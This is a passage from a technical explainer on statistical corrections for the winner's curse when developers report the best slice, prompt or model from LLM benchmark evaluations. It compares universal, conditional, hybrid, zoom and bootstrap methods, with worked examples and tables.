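The 95% guarantee applies to the whole procedure of running the suite, choosing a slice and reporting its interval. Berk and colleagues therefore call it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to ask whether the guarantee holds for each of two particular results.

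Coverage after selection is an average over the possible winners, as Kuchibhotla and colleagues show by splitting it up:

P(θ(J) ∈ C(J)) = Σ P(J = j) × P(θ(j) ∈ C(j) | J = j)

The left side can be 95% even if coverage is much lower for a particular winner. Suppose the true score is 80% on the chemistry slice and 60% on each of the other 49, and the standard errors are known. Chemistry wins about 97% of the time, and the interval contains the winner's true score in more than 99% of all evaluations. In the 3% or so of evaluations where another slice wins, usually with a very lucky score, the interval contains that slice's true score only about three times in four. If the art slice wins, a reader who had good reason to expect chemistry should trust the interval less than the 95% suggests.

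Selective publication causes a similar problem. The guarantee limits wrong intervals to 5% of all evaluations, including those the developer keeps private. If the developer publishes only the most impressive tenth of its evaluations, all the wrong intervals could be among them, and up to half of the published intervals could be wrong.

Conditional methods guarantee 95% coverage for each possible winner, but they require the analyst to state the selection rule precisely and can produce very long intervals when the choice was close. Zrnic and Fithian (2022), in *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that the expected length is infinite for some common selection problems. Zrnic and Fithian find that simultaneous intervals are shorter than conditional ones when two candidates have nearly equal true scores. When one candidate is far ahead, the conditional interval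 is shorter and approaches the ordinary one.

### Is the interval too wide?

The usual objection to universal intervals is that they protect against choices nobody would make. Zrnic and Fithian describe a clinical trial of many treatments, most of them clearly ineffective. A universal interval for the best treatment must still be widened to allow for all the treatments that had no chance of being selected. In the earlier example, with one slice at 90% and the rest at 60%, the universal interval is two-thirds wider than the ordinary one, which was already about right.

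Kuchibhotla and colleagues concede that because their intervals don't depend on how the analyst chose, they are no narrower when the analyst used only one simple selection rule. Each rule has its own smallest valid multiplier, which is below K for most rules.

Berk and colleagues reply that few analysts follow one rule. They may run several formal procedures, inspect some plots, and then drop a predictor because it costs too much to measure. A developer might similarly run the suite under ten prompts, abandon two that make the model slow, look at a chart of the rest and choose a result that suits the product. The universal interval's coverage guarantee applies to that process, while the guarantee of an interval designed for "report the highest score" does not. The universal guarantee also holds if the developer changes the rule halfway or restarts the search with the same candidates and scores.

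People may be unable to describe how they chose what to report. Auerbach and colleagues report that researchers who study social and economic networks sometimes can't say formally how they chose the groups they compare. Even a developer who remembers every step may leave some out of the announcement. For this reason, Berk and colleagues question the value of ever tighter intervals that hold only under strictly controlled conditions. They want readers to be able to tell which findings are safe despite unreported searching.

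Knowing the selection rule doesn't always give a shorter interval, either. In simulated regressions, Bachoc and colleagues found that their universal intervals were often shorter than intervals tailored to particular selection procedures, even in scenarios the tailored methods were designed for. This may not carry over to benchmark slices, which differ from regression, but it weakens the assumption that universal intervals must be wider.

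The objection is strongest when software makes the choice by a written rule, such as a test pipeline that always publishes the highest-scoring prompt, because the extra width then gives protection that nobody needs. The objection is weakest for an outside auditor, who usually has at most the developer's account of the search.

### An application to networks

In July 2026 Auerbach and colleagues applied the method to networks, where researchers often use the same connections to choose groups and to measure how dense those groups are. To show how this can mislead, they generated a network in which every pair of members was equally likely to be linked. A clustering algorithm then picked a "core" of 12 members. About 21% of the possible links within the core were present, compared with 3% among the 72 other members in the drawing. The ordinary 95% intervals were 11–31% and 2–3%, which would have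 convinced most readers that the core was real.

The candidates here are all the pairs of groups that a researcher could form, apart from very small groups. Their number grows exponentially with the size of the network, so the multiplier is much larger than for 50 slices. Even with this correction, Auerbach and colleagues found evidence in 50 college Facebook networks that people connect more with others who share their graduation year or their status as students or faculty. They found no such evidence for gender, major or residence. They also found evidence of a hub-and-spoke pattern in a trade network, but relatively little evidence that a network of job changes was divided into separate labor markets.

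## Computing the interval when the candidates are listed

An analyst who has the list of candidates and the item-by-item scores can compute the wider interval in five steps.

1. Before the evaluation, write down every slice, prompt variant and combination whose score could appear in the announcement.
2. Run the model and save its score on every item under every prompt variant.
3. Compute each candidate's score and standard error.
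4. Find K, the multiplier for the whole list.
5. Report the chosen score with K standard errors on either side, and state how many candidates were on the list.

The result is valid however the developer chose from the list.

### The list and the table of scores

In the running example, the list has 50 lines, one per slice, or 51 if the developer might also headline the score on the whole suite. If the developer could report any of these 51 scores with any of 20 prompt variants, the list has 20 × 51 = 1,020 lines. If the developer would also consider announcing the combined score on two subjects, the list needs another 1,225 lines per prompt, one for each pair of slices. The list grows quickly because the choices multiply, but K grows much more slowly.

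The saved scores form a table with one row per item and one column per prompt. For 5,000 items and 20 prompts, the table has 100,000 entries, so the file is small. Anyone with the table can recompute every listed score. Published averages are not enough to compute K, which depends on whether prompts failed on the same items.

### Bonferroni and Šidák values

The simplest value of K comes from the Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If each of m intervals misses its target with probability α/m, the chance that any of them misses is at most α. For 50 slices and α = 0.05, each interval may miss 0.1% of the time, or 0.05% on each side:

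K = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2m)) = Φ⁻¹(0.9995) = 3.29

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors on the bell curve.

The Šidák correction is slightly less strict. If the m errors are independent, all the intervals contain their true values with probability 1 − α when each one has coverage (1 − α)^(1/m). For 50 slices, each interval needs 99.897% coverage, so K is 3.28. If the errors are jointly normal, this K is also large enough when they are correlated.

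| Candidates | Bonferroni K | Šidák K | Interval around 71% (Šidák) | Šidák K for a lower limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 62–80% | 1.64 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 2.80 | 58–84% | 2.57 |
| 50 | 3.29 | 3.28 | 56–86% | 3.08 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 3.47 | 55–87% | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 4.05 | 53–89% | 3.88 |

The best of the 50 slices scored 71% on 100 items, with a standard error of 4.54 points. The margin is 3.28 × 4.54 = 14.9 points, so the interval runs from about 56% to 86%, which includes the true score of 60%. To reduce this to the ordinary margin of 8.9 points, the developer would need about 280 items per slice.

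Some announcements claim only that a model scores "at least" a given value. A developer who decides in advance to publish only a lower limit can allocate the whole 5% error rate to that side. K is then 3.08 and the limit is 57%, one percentage point above the lower end of the two-sided interval.

Going from 50 candidates to 1,000 widens the interval by less than a quarter. For a short list of separate slices, there is little reason to use anything more complicated than these formulas.

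### The bootstrap value of K

The Bonferroni and Šidák formulas ignore the correlation between prompt variants run on the same items. Bachoc and colleagues take it into account by calculating K from bell-curve errors that have the same correlations as the candidates. An analyst can estimate those correlations from the table of item scores. Kuchibhotla and colleagues use a multiplier bootstrap for a similar calculation in regression, giving each observation a random weight. For benchmark scores it looks like this, where x(i,j) is the score on item i under candidate j's prompt:

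```
for each candidate j:
    X(j)   = average of x(i,j) over its n(j) items
    d(i,j) = (x(i,j) − X(j)) / n(j) if item i belongs to j, otherwise 0
    se(j)  = square root of the sum of d(i,j)² over all items

repeat 10,000 times:
    for each item i:
        draw one random weight g(i) from a standard bell curve
    for each candidate j:
        t(j) = (sum of g(i) × d(i,j) over all items) / se(j)
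    record the largest |t(j)|

K = the 95th percentile of the recorded values
```

Each round simulates the errors of one repeated evaluation and records the largest error. With 10,000 rounds, the random error in K is about 0.01.

Each item gets a single weight, which all candidates share. If item 17 gets a large positive weight, the simulated error rises for every prompt that answered it correctly and falls for every prompt that didn't. Two prompts with identical answers get identical values of t(j) in every round, so together they count as one candidate. Overlapping slices partly move together too, because "chemistry" and "all sciences" share the weights of the chemistry items. If the program drew new weights for each candidate, it would lose these correlations and return roughly the Šidák value. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shares one weight per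 item across all the systems and search budgets it compares, for the same reason.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain average, which has a simple formula, but no such formula exists for the largest of many correlated errors. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they report a treatment's effect in many groups of patients. *Efficient estimation of subgroup treatment effects using multi-source data* (2024) also solves it with a single bootstrapped multiplier for all the groups.

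### Comparing prompts with a baseline

Developers often want to announce an improvement over a baseline rather than a score. Each candidate is then a difference, and x(i,j) is the new prompt's score on item i minus the baseline's. Scoring both prompts on the same items usually makes the standard error of the difference smaller, because hard items are hard for both. If two prompts each score 60% on the same 100 items and their item scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 3.1 points, compared with 6.9 points if each prompt had its own items.

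In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) tested whether any of 36 prompts beat an original prompt at detecting toxic comments, measured by accuracy on whichever of eight groups of comments the model handled worst. They used the ordinary bootstrap, which redraws the items instead of weighting them. In each of 4,000 rounds, they used the same redrawn items for all 36 prompts, subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its gain on those items, and recorded the largest difference. This difference averaged 2.7 points, so the best of 36 useless prompts would seem to gain that much by luck, more than the 1.9 points the best real prompt gained.

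Ranking models requires the same care. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and found that claims about their order were reliable only after both pairing the questions and correcting for the number of comparisons. *The Leaderboard Lottery* uses a paired bootstrap to find every model that could plausibly be the best. On six simulated leaderboard tasks calibrated to real data, this set contained 8 to 35 models.

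### How much correlation saves

Suppose the developer runs 20 prompts on each of the 50 slices. The slices are independent, but prompts on the same slice have correlated errors.

| Correlation between prompts | K for 1,000 candidates | Margin around 71% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.05 | 18.4 points |
| 0.8 | 3.89 | 17.6 points |
| 0.95 | 3.64 | 16.5 points |
| 1 | 3.28 | 14.9 points |

Even a correlation of 0.8 narrows the interval by only 4%, because K depends on rare, large errors, and a single unusual prompt among 1,000 candidates is enough to produce such an error.

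Correlation reduces the average exaggeration much more. If 100 prompts on a single slice all have a true score of 60%, the best will score about 12.3 points too high on average when their errors are independent, and 5.5 points too high when the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, an August 2026 preprint, measured how similar real prompts are, using two small language models, three text-classification tasks and pools of 105 to 111 prompts. By two estimates, these pools behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. One estimate, the participation ratio, summarizes the correlations between candidates. If every pair among m candidates has the same correlation ρ, it equals m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²), so values of 1.5 and 3.5 correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.5.

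It would be tempting to put this effective number into the Šidák formula, but the interval would be too narrow. The 100 prompts with a correlation of 0.8 have a participation ratio of 1.6, which would give a K of 2.14. The correct K is 2.92. With 2.14, the intervals would all be right together only about 73% of the time. There is no single effective number for this pool:

| What the analyst wants to match | Equivalent number of independent prompts |
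|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1.6 |
| Average exaggeration of the best score | between 4 and 5 |
| K for a 95% interval | about 14 |

The preprint's results show a similar gap. On one task, picking the best of 100 prompts on 100 items overstated the chosen prompt's accuracy by 8.8 points. The standard error of a right-or-wrong score on 100 items is at most 5 points, so the best of four independent prompts would score only about 5 points too high on average. Reaching 8.8 points would take about 16.

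The preprint also compares six ways of reporting the winner. A correction based on the raw number of prompts overshot so badly that it did worse than no correction, while one based on the effective number matched or beat every other method on mean squared error. This is good evidence against subtracting the bias expected from 100 independent prompts, but weaker evidence against a large K, because a universal interval doesn't shift the score and has to cover selection rules other than "report the highest". An analyst with the item table can compute K with the bootstrap, which doesn't require an effective number.

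The source of the prompts also seems to matter. Prompts written by a language model contributed only 0.017 to 0.041 effective candidates each, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases. Part of this difference may come from group size. A group's effective number can't fall below one, so seven prompts always contribute at least 0.14 each, however similar they are.

### Small slices and near-perfect scores

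An interval with K = 3.28 relies on the tails of the bell curve, where the approximation is least accurate for right-or-wrong scores. Suppose there are 50 slices of 100 questions each, and the true score is 95% on all of them. A slice with 99 correct answers has an estimated standard error of only 1 point, so its interval extends down only to 95.7% and misses the true score. A slice with 100 correct answers has an interval of zero width, which also misses it. At least one slice gets 99 or 100 correct in about 85% of evaluations, so the corrected interval for the best slice contains the true score only about 15% of the time.

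Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limits do not use the bell-curve approximation. The lower limit is the true score at which a result at least as high as the observed one would have probability α/(2m). The upper limit is the true score at which a result at least as low would have that same probability. Statistical software includes this calculation, so the analyst only has to change the confidence level from 95% to 1 − α/m, which is 99.9% for 50 slices.

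| Result | Normal interval, K = 3.28 | Exact interval at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 71 of 100 | 56–86% | 54–84% |
| 100 of 100 | 100–100% | 93–100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 68–100% |

These limits are valid whatever the correlation between candidates, as long as the items within each slice are independent. They are calculated from whole numbers of right and wrong answers, so they don't apply directly to partial credit.

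In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that the usual 95% interval can be too narrow even without selection. It contained the true score only 92.5% of the time in simulations with 100 items and true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. They prefer the Wilson interval, another formula for proportions, because exact limits tend to be wider than necessary. But exact limits are the safer choice for a corrected interval, because correcting for 50 slices requires a confidence level of 99.9% for each, and their tests only covered levels from 80% to 99.5%.

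The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of small slices. If the model answered every item in a slice correctly, every redrawn sample is perfect too, and the multiplier bootstrap divides by a standard error of zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that in small groups the bootstrap usually fails in the same way as the normal approximation. When some slices are small or have near-perfect scores, the analyst can use exact limits at the Bonferroni level for every candidate on the list.

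Another approach is to borrow information from the larger slices. In tests on medical data, *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) got close to the intended coverage by pooling the variance across groups, while separate variance estimates gave intervals that were too narrow. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) bootstrap the largest error over overlapping groups and also recommend a shared variance in most cases. Their scaling formula sets a minimum group size so that tiny groups can't dominate the calculation. Without any scaling, every group would get the same margin, and the smallest groups would make it too wide to be useful for the rest.

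Cutting a suite into more slices makes it harder for gains to reach significance, even if the developer never reports most of the slices. Marchenko and Somov randomly split the test examples for a language-reasoning task into ten groups. Their analysis found 17 significant gains before the split and none after it, although the model's answers were the same.

### Clustered items and repeated runs

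When several questions are about one passage, the pseudocode needs one random weight per passage instead of one per question. The analyst replaces the individual d(i,j) values with their sum over the questions about each passage. The resulting se(j) is the clustered standard error that Miller recommends. It was 1.10 times the simple standard error on RACE-H, a reading test, and 1.88 times on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions translated into several languages.

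MGSM also shows why the weights must be shared across slices. If a developer reports the best language, the slices have no items in common, but each contains its own version of the same 250 questions. Giving each original question one weight, used in every language, keeps its versions linked.

In the running example, suppose each slice of 100 questions has 20 passages with five questions each, and scores within a passage have a correlation of 0.2. The standard error rises from 4.5 to 6.1 points, and the corrected interval around 71% becomes 51–91%. Even this interval may be too narrow with only 20 passages. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors were unreliable for small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage across sample sizes.

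Clustering can widen intervals without changing the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals, in 200 groups of six pairs. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, but all 10,000 resamples gave the same ranking of the models.

If the model answers each of 100 items five times, the analyst should average the five scores for each item and treat the result as one item score. If the model always gives the same answer, counting the runs as 500 items would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. Extra runs help when answers vary. In Miller's example, where the items range evenly from impossible to certain, a second run cuts the variance of the score by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the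 US standards agency, advises running more trials per item to estimate accuracy on the wider population of questions more precisely. A developer who might report the best of the five runs has to list each run as a candidate.

### Candidates missing from the list

Suppose the developer computes K for 50 slices but tried 20 prompts on each. If the errors in all 1,000 estimates were independent, the intervals would all contain their true values only 36% of the time instead of 95%. If the errors for prompts on the same slice had a correlation of 0.8, the figure would be 66%. Readers could not detect the mistake from the published interval.

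The candidates most likely to be left off the list are those nobody intends to report, such as an early prompt that failed, a run with another grader, or a combined slice that someone looked at once. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, counts all its candidates. It ranks nine models and highlights the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, but corrects for all 36 possible pairs.

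Listing too many candidates does little harm. Adding 50 that the developer never seriously considers raises K from 3.28 to 3.47 and widens the interval by 6%. If the analyst later finds in the run logs that the developer had planned and tested prompts missing from the list, the analyst can add them and recompute K. This doesn't work for a slice that someone invented after looking at the scores.

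## Narrower corrections when the selection rule is known

An auditor who has every candidate's score and knows that the developer reported the highest can sometimes use a narrower interval than the universal one. The universal interval also guards against choices the developer never made. In the running example, the best of 50 slices scored 71% and the universal interval runs from 56% to 86%. How much narrower the auditor's interval can be depends mainly on how far the other slices scored below the best one. The auditor can use the table of scores to check that the reported slice scored highest, but not that the table includes every candidate.

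### A shorter upper end

The highest score is much more likely to be too high than too low. If the slices' errors are independent, a slice is less likely to score highest when its score is too low by chance. Among evaluations where it does score highest, its score is therefore more than 1.96 standard errors too low at most 2.5% of the time, so the upper end of the interval can keep the ordinary margin. The lower end still needs 3.28 standard errors, because any of the 50 slices could have scored highest by chance. The interval becomes 56–80% instead of 56–86%.

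Zrnic and Fithian note that existing methods of this kind all require independent scores, so they suit slices with separate items but not prompts run on the same items. The narrowing is also at the upper end of the interval, while a reader who suspects exaggeration cares most about the lower end. The auditor must also check that the reported slice had the highest score. If the developer always reported the slice furthest from the average in either direction, this interval would contain the true score in only about half of evaluations.

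### Conditional intervals

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, study the best-performing treatment in an experiment, which is the same statistical problem as the best slice. Their conditional interval takes into account that the winner had to beat the runner-up. If the runner-up scored 69%, the best slice could only have won with a score above 69%, so the auditor compares its 71% with a bell curve cut off at 69%. For any proposed true score θ, the chance that a winning score would be at least 71% is

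P(X ≥ 71 | X > 69) = [1 − Φ((71 − θ)/se)] / [1 − Φ((69 − θ)/se)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard errors. The 95% interval contains every θ for which this chance is between 2.5% and 97.5%. The θ that makes it 50% is a corrected point estimate, equally likely to be too high or too low. Here it is about 65%.

| Runner-up's score | Ordinary interval | Conditional interval | Universal interval |
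|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 62–80% | 61–80% | 56–86% |
| 69% | 62–80% | 33–79% | 56–86% |

The conditional interval is shorter than the universal one only when the winner is clear. With a runner-up at 70%, its lower end would fall below zero. A slice with a much lower true score that won by being very lucky would be expected to win narrowly, so a narrow win can't rule out a much lower true score.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains the same trade-off through tests. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as high as the observed one if the true score were no better than a reference value. With 50 slices, the simultaneous test, a Bonferroni correction, counts the best slice as better than the reference if its p-value is below 0.05/50, or 0.001. The conditional test instead requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 times the second smallest. Suppose the reference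 is 60% and the best slice scores 71%, which gives a p-value of 0.012. The slice passes the conditional test if the runner-up scores 61%, which sets the threshold at 0.021, but fails if the runner-up scores 69%, which lowers the threshold to 0.0017. The conditional test can do better than the simultaneous one only if some candidates are truly worse than the reference.

Conditional inference works better for prompts than the 50-slice example suggests. Applying the formula of Andrews and colleagues to candidates with equal standard errors and correlation ρ, the cut-off moves from the runner-up's score to

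X(winner) − [X(winner) − X(runner-up)] / (1 − ρ)

Prompts run on the same items share most of their random error, so even a small lead is fairly good evidence. If two prompts have a correlation of 0.8, a 2-point lead counts as much as a 10-point lead between independent slices.

The method requires normally distributed errors with known or well-estimated variances and correlations. It doesn't allow perfectly correlated candidates, such as two prompts that produce the same answers. It also assumes a single winner, but with 100 right-or-wrong items per slice, the top two will often tie.

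### Hybrid intervals

Andrews and colleagues combine the conditional and universal approaches to prevent extremely long intervals. For 50 slices, the steps are:

1. Compute a universal interval at 99.5% instead of 95%. K is then 3.89, and the interval around 71% is 53–89%.
2. Apply the conditional formula, with the extra condition that the true score lies inside that interval.
3. Use 2.26% in each tail instead of 2.5%, because the interval from the first step misses the true score up to 0.5% of the time.

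With a runner-up at 69%, the hybrid interval is 53–79%, which is shorter than the universal interval but has a lower end 3 points lower. With a runner-up at 61%, it almost matches the conditional interval. The drawback of this stability is that the hybrid method guarantees 95% coverage only on average over winners, not for each possible winner.

A fundraising experiment by Karlan and List shows how much the methods can differ. They sent about 50,000 past donors either one of 36 versions of an offer to match donations or a control letter without an offer. The best version raised $1.52 per person and the second best $1.51.

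| Method | Estimate for the best letter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1.52 | $0.83 to $2.20 |
| Universal | – | $0.40 to $2.63 |
| Conditional | −$7.49 | −$47.66 to $1.42 |
| Hybrid | $0.20 | $0.19 to $1.47 |

An average donation can't be negative, so the conditional result is useless here. The hybrid interval is the shortest in the table, but its estimate of $0.20 is hard to believe when the 36 letters averaged $0.92. In simulations that Andrews and colleagues based on this experiment, the hybrid interval had 97% coverage and a typical length of $2.56, compared with $3.08 for the universal interval and $5.91 for the conditional one.

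The same approach works for low scores, which matter in tests for dangerous capabilities. Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022), in *Inference for Losers*, correct the score at every position in a ranking, because scores near the top tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low.

### Leaving out slices that could not have won

If only 5 of the 50 slices are near the top, correcting for all 50 seems unnecessary. With five candidates, K is 2.57 instead of 3.28, and the interval around 71% would shrink to 59–83%. But the auditor can't just count the slices that look close to the top, because luck also affects which ones look close.

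The locally simultaneous method of Zrnic and Fithian uses part of the 5% error allowance for this screening. If screening uses 0.5%, the remaining 4.5% gives a K of 2.61 for five slices, so screening increases K only slightly. The method then corrects for every slice whose score is within 4q of the winner's, where q is the margin of a 99.5% universal interval for all 50 slices.

The factor of four allows for luck in both the observed evaluation and an imagined repeat. In 99.5% of evaluations, every score is within q of its true score. A slice's true score could therefore be up to q above or below its observed score, and its score in a repeat could be up to another q away. The winner could drop by up to 2q and a rival could rise by up to 2q, so any rival within 4q of the winner might plausibly have won.

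The correction is valid here, although using a list that depends on the scores would normally invalidate it. For any given true scores, the slices that could plausibly win form a fixed set, though the auditor doesn't know which slices are in it. Whenever all the errors are within q, this set contains the winner and the screened list contains the whole set. Correcting for the screened list therefore gives an interval at least as wide as correcting for the fixed set would.

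In the running example, q is about 19 points, so the method drops only slices that trail by more than 76 points. The winner scored 71%, so no slice can trail by that much. The auditor would need about 650 items per slice to exclude slices 30 points behind, and about 5,800 to exclude slices 10 points behind. Zrnic and Fithian also give a version for scores between 0 and 1 that doesn't rely on the bell curve, but its simplest form raises the cutoff to 89 points. Small slices therefore don't benefit from this method, although a modified version ensures that they aren't worse off.

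Comparing prompts on shared items hardly helps, because the cut-off depends on each prompt's own error rather than on the error of the difference.

### The zoom correction

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, designed a second method specifically for winners. It gives each candidate a wider margin the further its true score trails the best one, rather than dividing the error allowance in advance. A candidate far behind then has almost no chance of exceeding its margin, which leaves nearly the whole 5% allowance for the close competitors.

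In the simplest version, S(r) is the chance that a single score misses its true score by more than r, and D(j) is the number of points by which candidate j trails the winner. The lower margin r solves

α = Σ S(max{r, (D(j) − r)/3})

and the upper margin solves the same equation with D(j) + r in place of D(j) − r. If every candidate is close to the winner, each term is S(r) and the result is the Bonferroni margin. A candidate far behind adds almost nothing to the sum, so r can be smaller.

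The lower end of the interval moves only if some candidate trails the best one by more than four Bonferroni margins, and the upper end moves only if one trails by more than two. In the running example, these distances are about 64 and 32 points. The worst slice trails the best by only about 22, so the interval doesn't change. If 45 of the slices trailed by 40 points, the upper end would move closer to the estimate, but the lower end would stay where it is.

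Larger slices change the result. Suppose each slice had 1,600 items, five slices scored about 71%, and the other 45 scored about 45%. The zoom correction would use a K of 2.58, the Bonferroni value for five candidates, and the margin would fall from 3.7 to 2.9 points.

This method also depends less on the selection rule. It produces a joint range for the true scores of all candidates, so it remains valid if the developer reports the second-best slice for practical reasons, though the interval for that slice needs a different formula and is often wider. When the candidates have equal standard errors, the winner's interval also covers the highest true score among them, which an evaluator needs when looking for the strongest tested capability.

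Zrnic and Fithian tested the zoom correction on model leaderboards, including image classifiers and 2024 Chatbot Arena data. They allowed for any correlation between the models' scores, so the same calculation works for prompts. The zoom intervals were all shorter than those from the full correction and the locally simultaneous method. In their simulations with normally distributed errors and known correlations, the hybrid method did about as well but became more conservative with many candidates.

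### Correcting the score at the top of a leaderboard

The methods so far mainly produce intervals. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how many points to subtract from the winning score itself. They study leaderboards, where the candidates are models that all attempted the same tasks. Their bootstrap works as follows:

1. From the N tasks, draw a smaller sample of m tasks with replacement, and rank the models on it.
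2. Subtract the top model's score on all N tasks from its score on the sample.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because small samples exaggerate more than the full benchmark does.

For a benchmark of 500 tasks, each bootstrap sample contains 268 draws. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500, but it works poorly when models are nearly tied because it treats small, lucky leads as real. In a smaller sample, the noise is larger than those leads, so closely matched models switch ranks more often.

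In the running example, the best slice's score is on average 11 points too high. If the auditor redraws items within each slice, the ordinary bootstrap would subtract about 8 points on average. Drawing 63 items per slice, the size given by the rule that Xu and colleagues use, would subtract 8.6, and drawing ten would subtract about 10.5. But smaller samples can subtract too much. If one slice truly scored 70% and the rest 60%, the best slice's score would be about 8 points too high, but samples of ten would still subtract about 10.

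Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. The largest was for LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 systems tied for the top score at 79.2%, and the correction reduced both to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

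To check the method, the researchers ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the chosen model on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average size of the error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the average exaggeration from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error of a single score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. The corrected 78.3% still needs an error bar because the correction removes the average bias but not the noise.

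The proof assumes a fixed pool of models and tasks drawn independently from one population. It also assumes that the models form tiers, with exactly equal true scores within each tier and clear gaps between tiers. Xu and colleagues call the exact ties an idealization. Real models usually differ slightly, and when those differences are about as large as the noise, the method may subtract too little or too much. The fixed pool is also unrealistic because developers submit new systems after seeing earlier scores. Nor can the correction account for results they never submitted.

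This method suits prompts that were all run on the same items, because each prompt can take the place of a model. Slices contain different items, so the auditor has to redraw items within each slice, which the proof doesn't directly cover.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections for experiments with several treatments and found that none was always best. The uncorrected score did best when the treatments differed greatly. When they were similar, the best method was cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and scores it on another. The bootstrap methods were sensitive to their settings, although Xu and colleagues found fairly stable corrections over a wide range of sample sizes. Berman and colleagues also point out that removing bias usually adds variance, so a corrected score may no longer show whether the winner beats the current default.

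### Sets of plausible winners

A developer who announces the best model or prompt is claiming which candidate is best, as well as how good it is. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) distinguishes comparing two models named in advance, for which an ordinary interval is enough, from claiming to have beaten a whole field, which requires a stated list of competitors and a correction for all of them.

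*The Leaderboard Lottery* (ICML 2026) describes a method that returns a set of models containing the truly best one with 95% probability. The method excludes a model only if it trails by too much to attribute to chance, after correcting for the number of comparisons. On six simulated leaderboards, the sets contained 8 to 35 models, and the reported winner was truly the best in 0% to 58% of cases. A set of 35 means that the test has too few items to separate those models from the best, not that they are all equally good.

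The zoom correction gives a similar set by keeping every candidate within two lower margins of the winner. In the running example, it would keep all 50 slices, which is correct because their true scores are equal. On the Chatbot Arena data, at 90% confidence, it reduced the set from nine models to six when Zrnic and Fithian ranked models by share of wins, and from two to one when they used the arena's usual strength rating.

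The published sets of plausible winners compare models, but the method also works for prompts, since it only needs each prompt's score on every item. It is less useful for slices, because the slice with the highest true score may just contain the easiest questions, and few readers need to know which one that is. Subjects matter more as a source of uncertainty about which model is best. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, find that model rankings vary substantially between the subjects of MMLU. Such a set computed from new questions on the same subjects could therefore leave out the model that would be best on other subjects.

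### Several candidates at once

Sometimes a developer keeps several prompts or configurations and wants an interval for each. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) controls the false coverage rate, the average share of reported intervals that are wrong. If a developer keeps five of 50 prompts and the rate is 5%, one of the five intervals could be wrong in up to a quarter of evaluations. Universal intervals give a stronger guarantee, with all five correct in at least 95% of evaluations.

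The method uses e-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, an e-value averages at most one, so large values are rare. Because the limit is on the average, it still gives an error guarantee when the data determine how many candidates the developer keeps and how strict each test must be. Unlike most methods in this section, it doesn't require the auditor to know the selection rule, as long as the developer chose from the list.

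Farzaneh and Simeone apply the e-value method to whole distributions, such as how often a model takes longer than two seconds to respond. If a developer keeps five of 50 configurations and tests each on 100 items, their formula gives a margin of at best about 21 percentage points at every point of the distribution. For a plain accuracy score, the universal interval is the better choice because it has a margin of only 15 points and a stronger guarantee. Even for distributions, reserving half the items for reporting would give a narrower margin of 19 points. In this example, the e-value method gives a narrower margin than splitting only if splitting would leave less than about 40% of the items for the final test.

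### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the auditor must know | What it estimates | If the reported candidate was not the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal interval | The full list and the item scores | True score of any reported candidate | Still valid |
| Shorter upper end | That the highest score was reported and the errors are independent | Winner's true score | The upper end may be too low; the lower end is still valid |
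| Conditional interval | The exact rule, all scores and their correlations | Winner's true score, with 95% coverage for each possible winner | No guarantee; the auditor needs a new formula for the actual rule |
| Hybrid interval | Same as for the conditional interval | Winner's true score, with 95% coverage on average | No guarantee |
| Locally simultaneous interval | The rule, all scores and a limit on their errors | True score of the selected candidate or candidates | No guarantee until the auditor repeats the screening with the actual rule |
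| Zoom correction | All scores and a limit on their errors | Winner's true score | Valid with the separate formula for other candidates |
| Bootstrap on smaller samples | Every model's or prompt's score on every task | Average exaggeration at each rank | Subtracts the wrong amount |
| Set of plausible winners | Every model's or prompt's score on every item | Which candidate is truly best | The set doesn't change |
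| E-value ranges | The full list and each kept candidate's item scores | Distribution of results for each kept candidate | Still valid, with 5% of ranges wrong on average |

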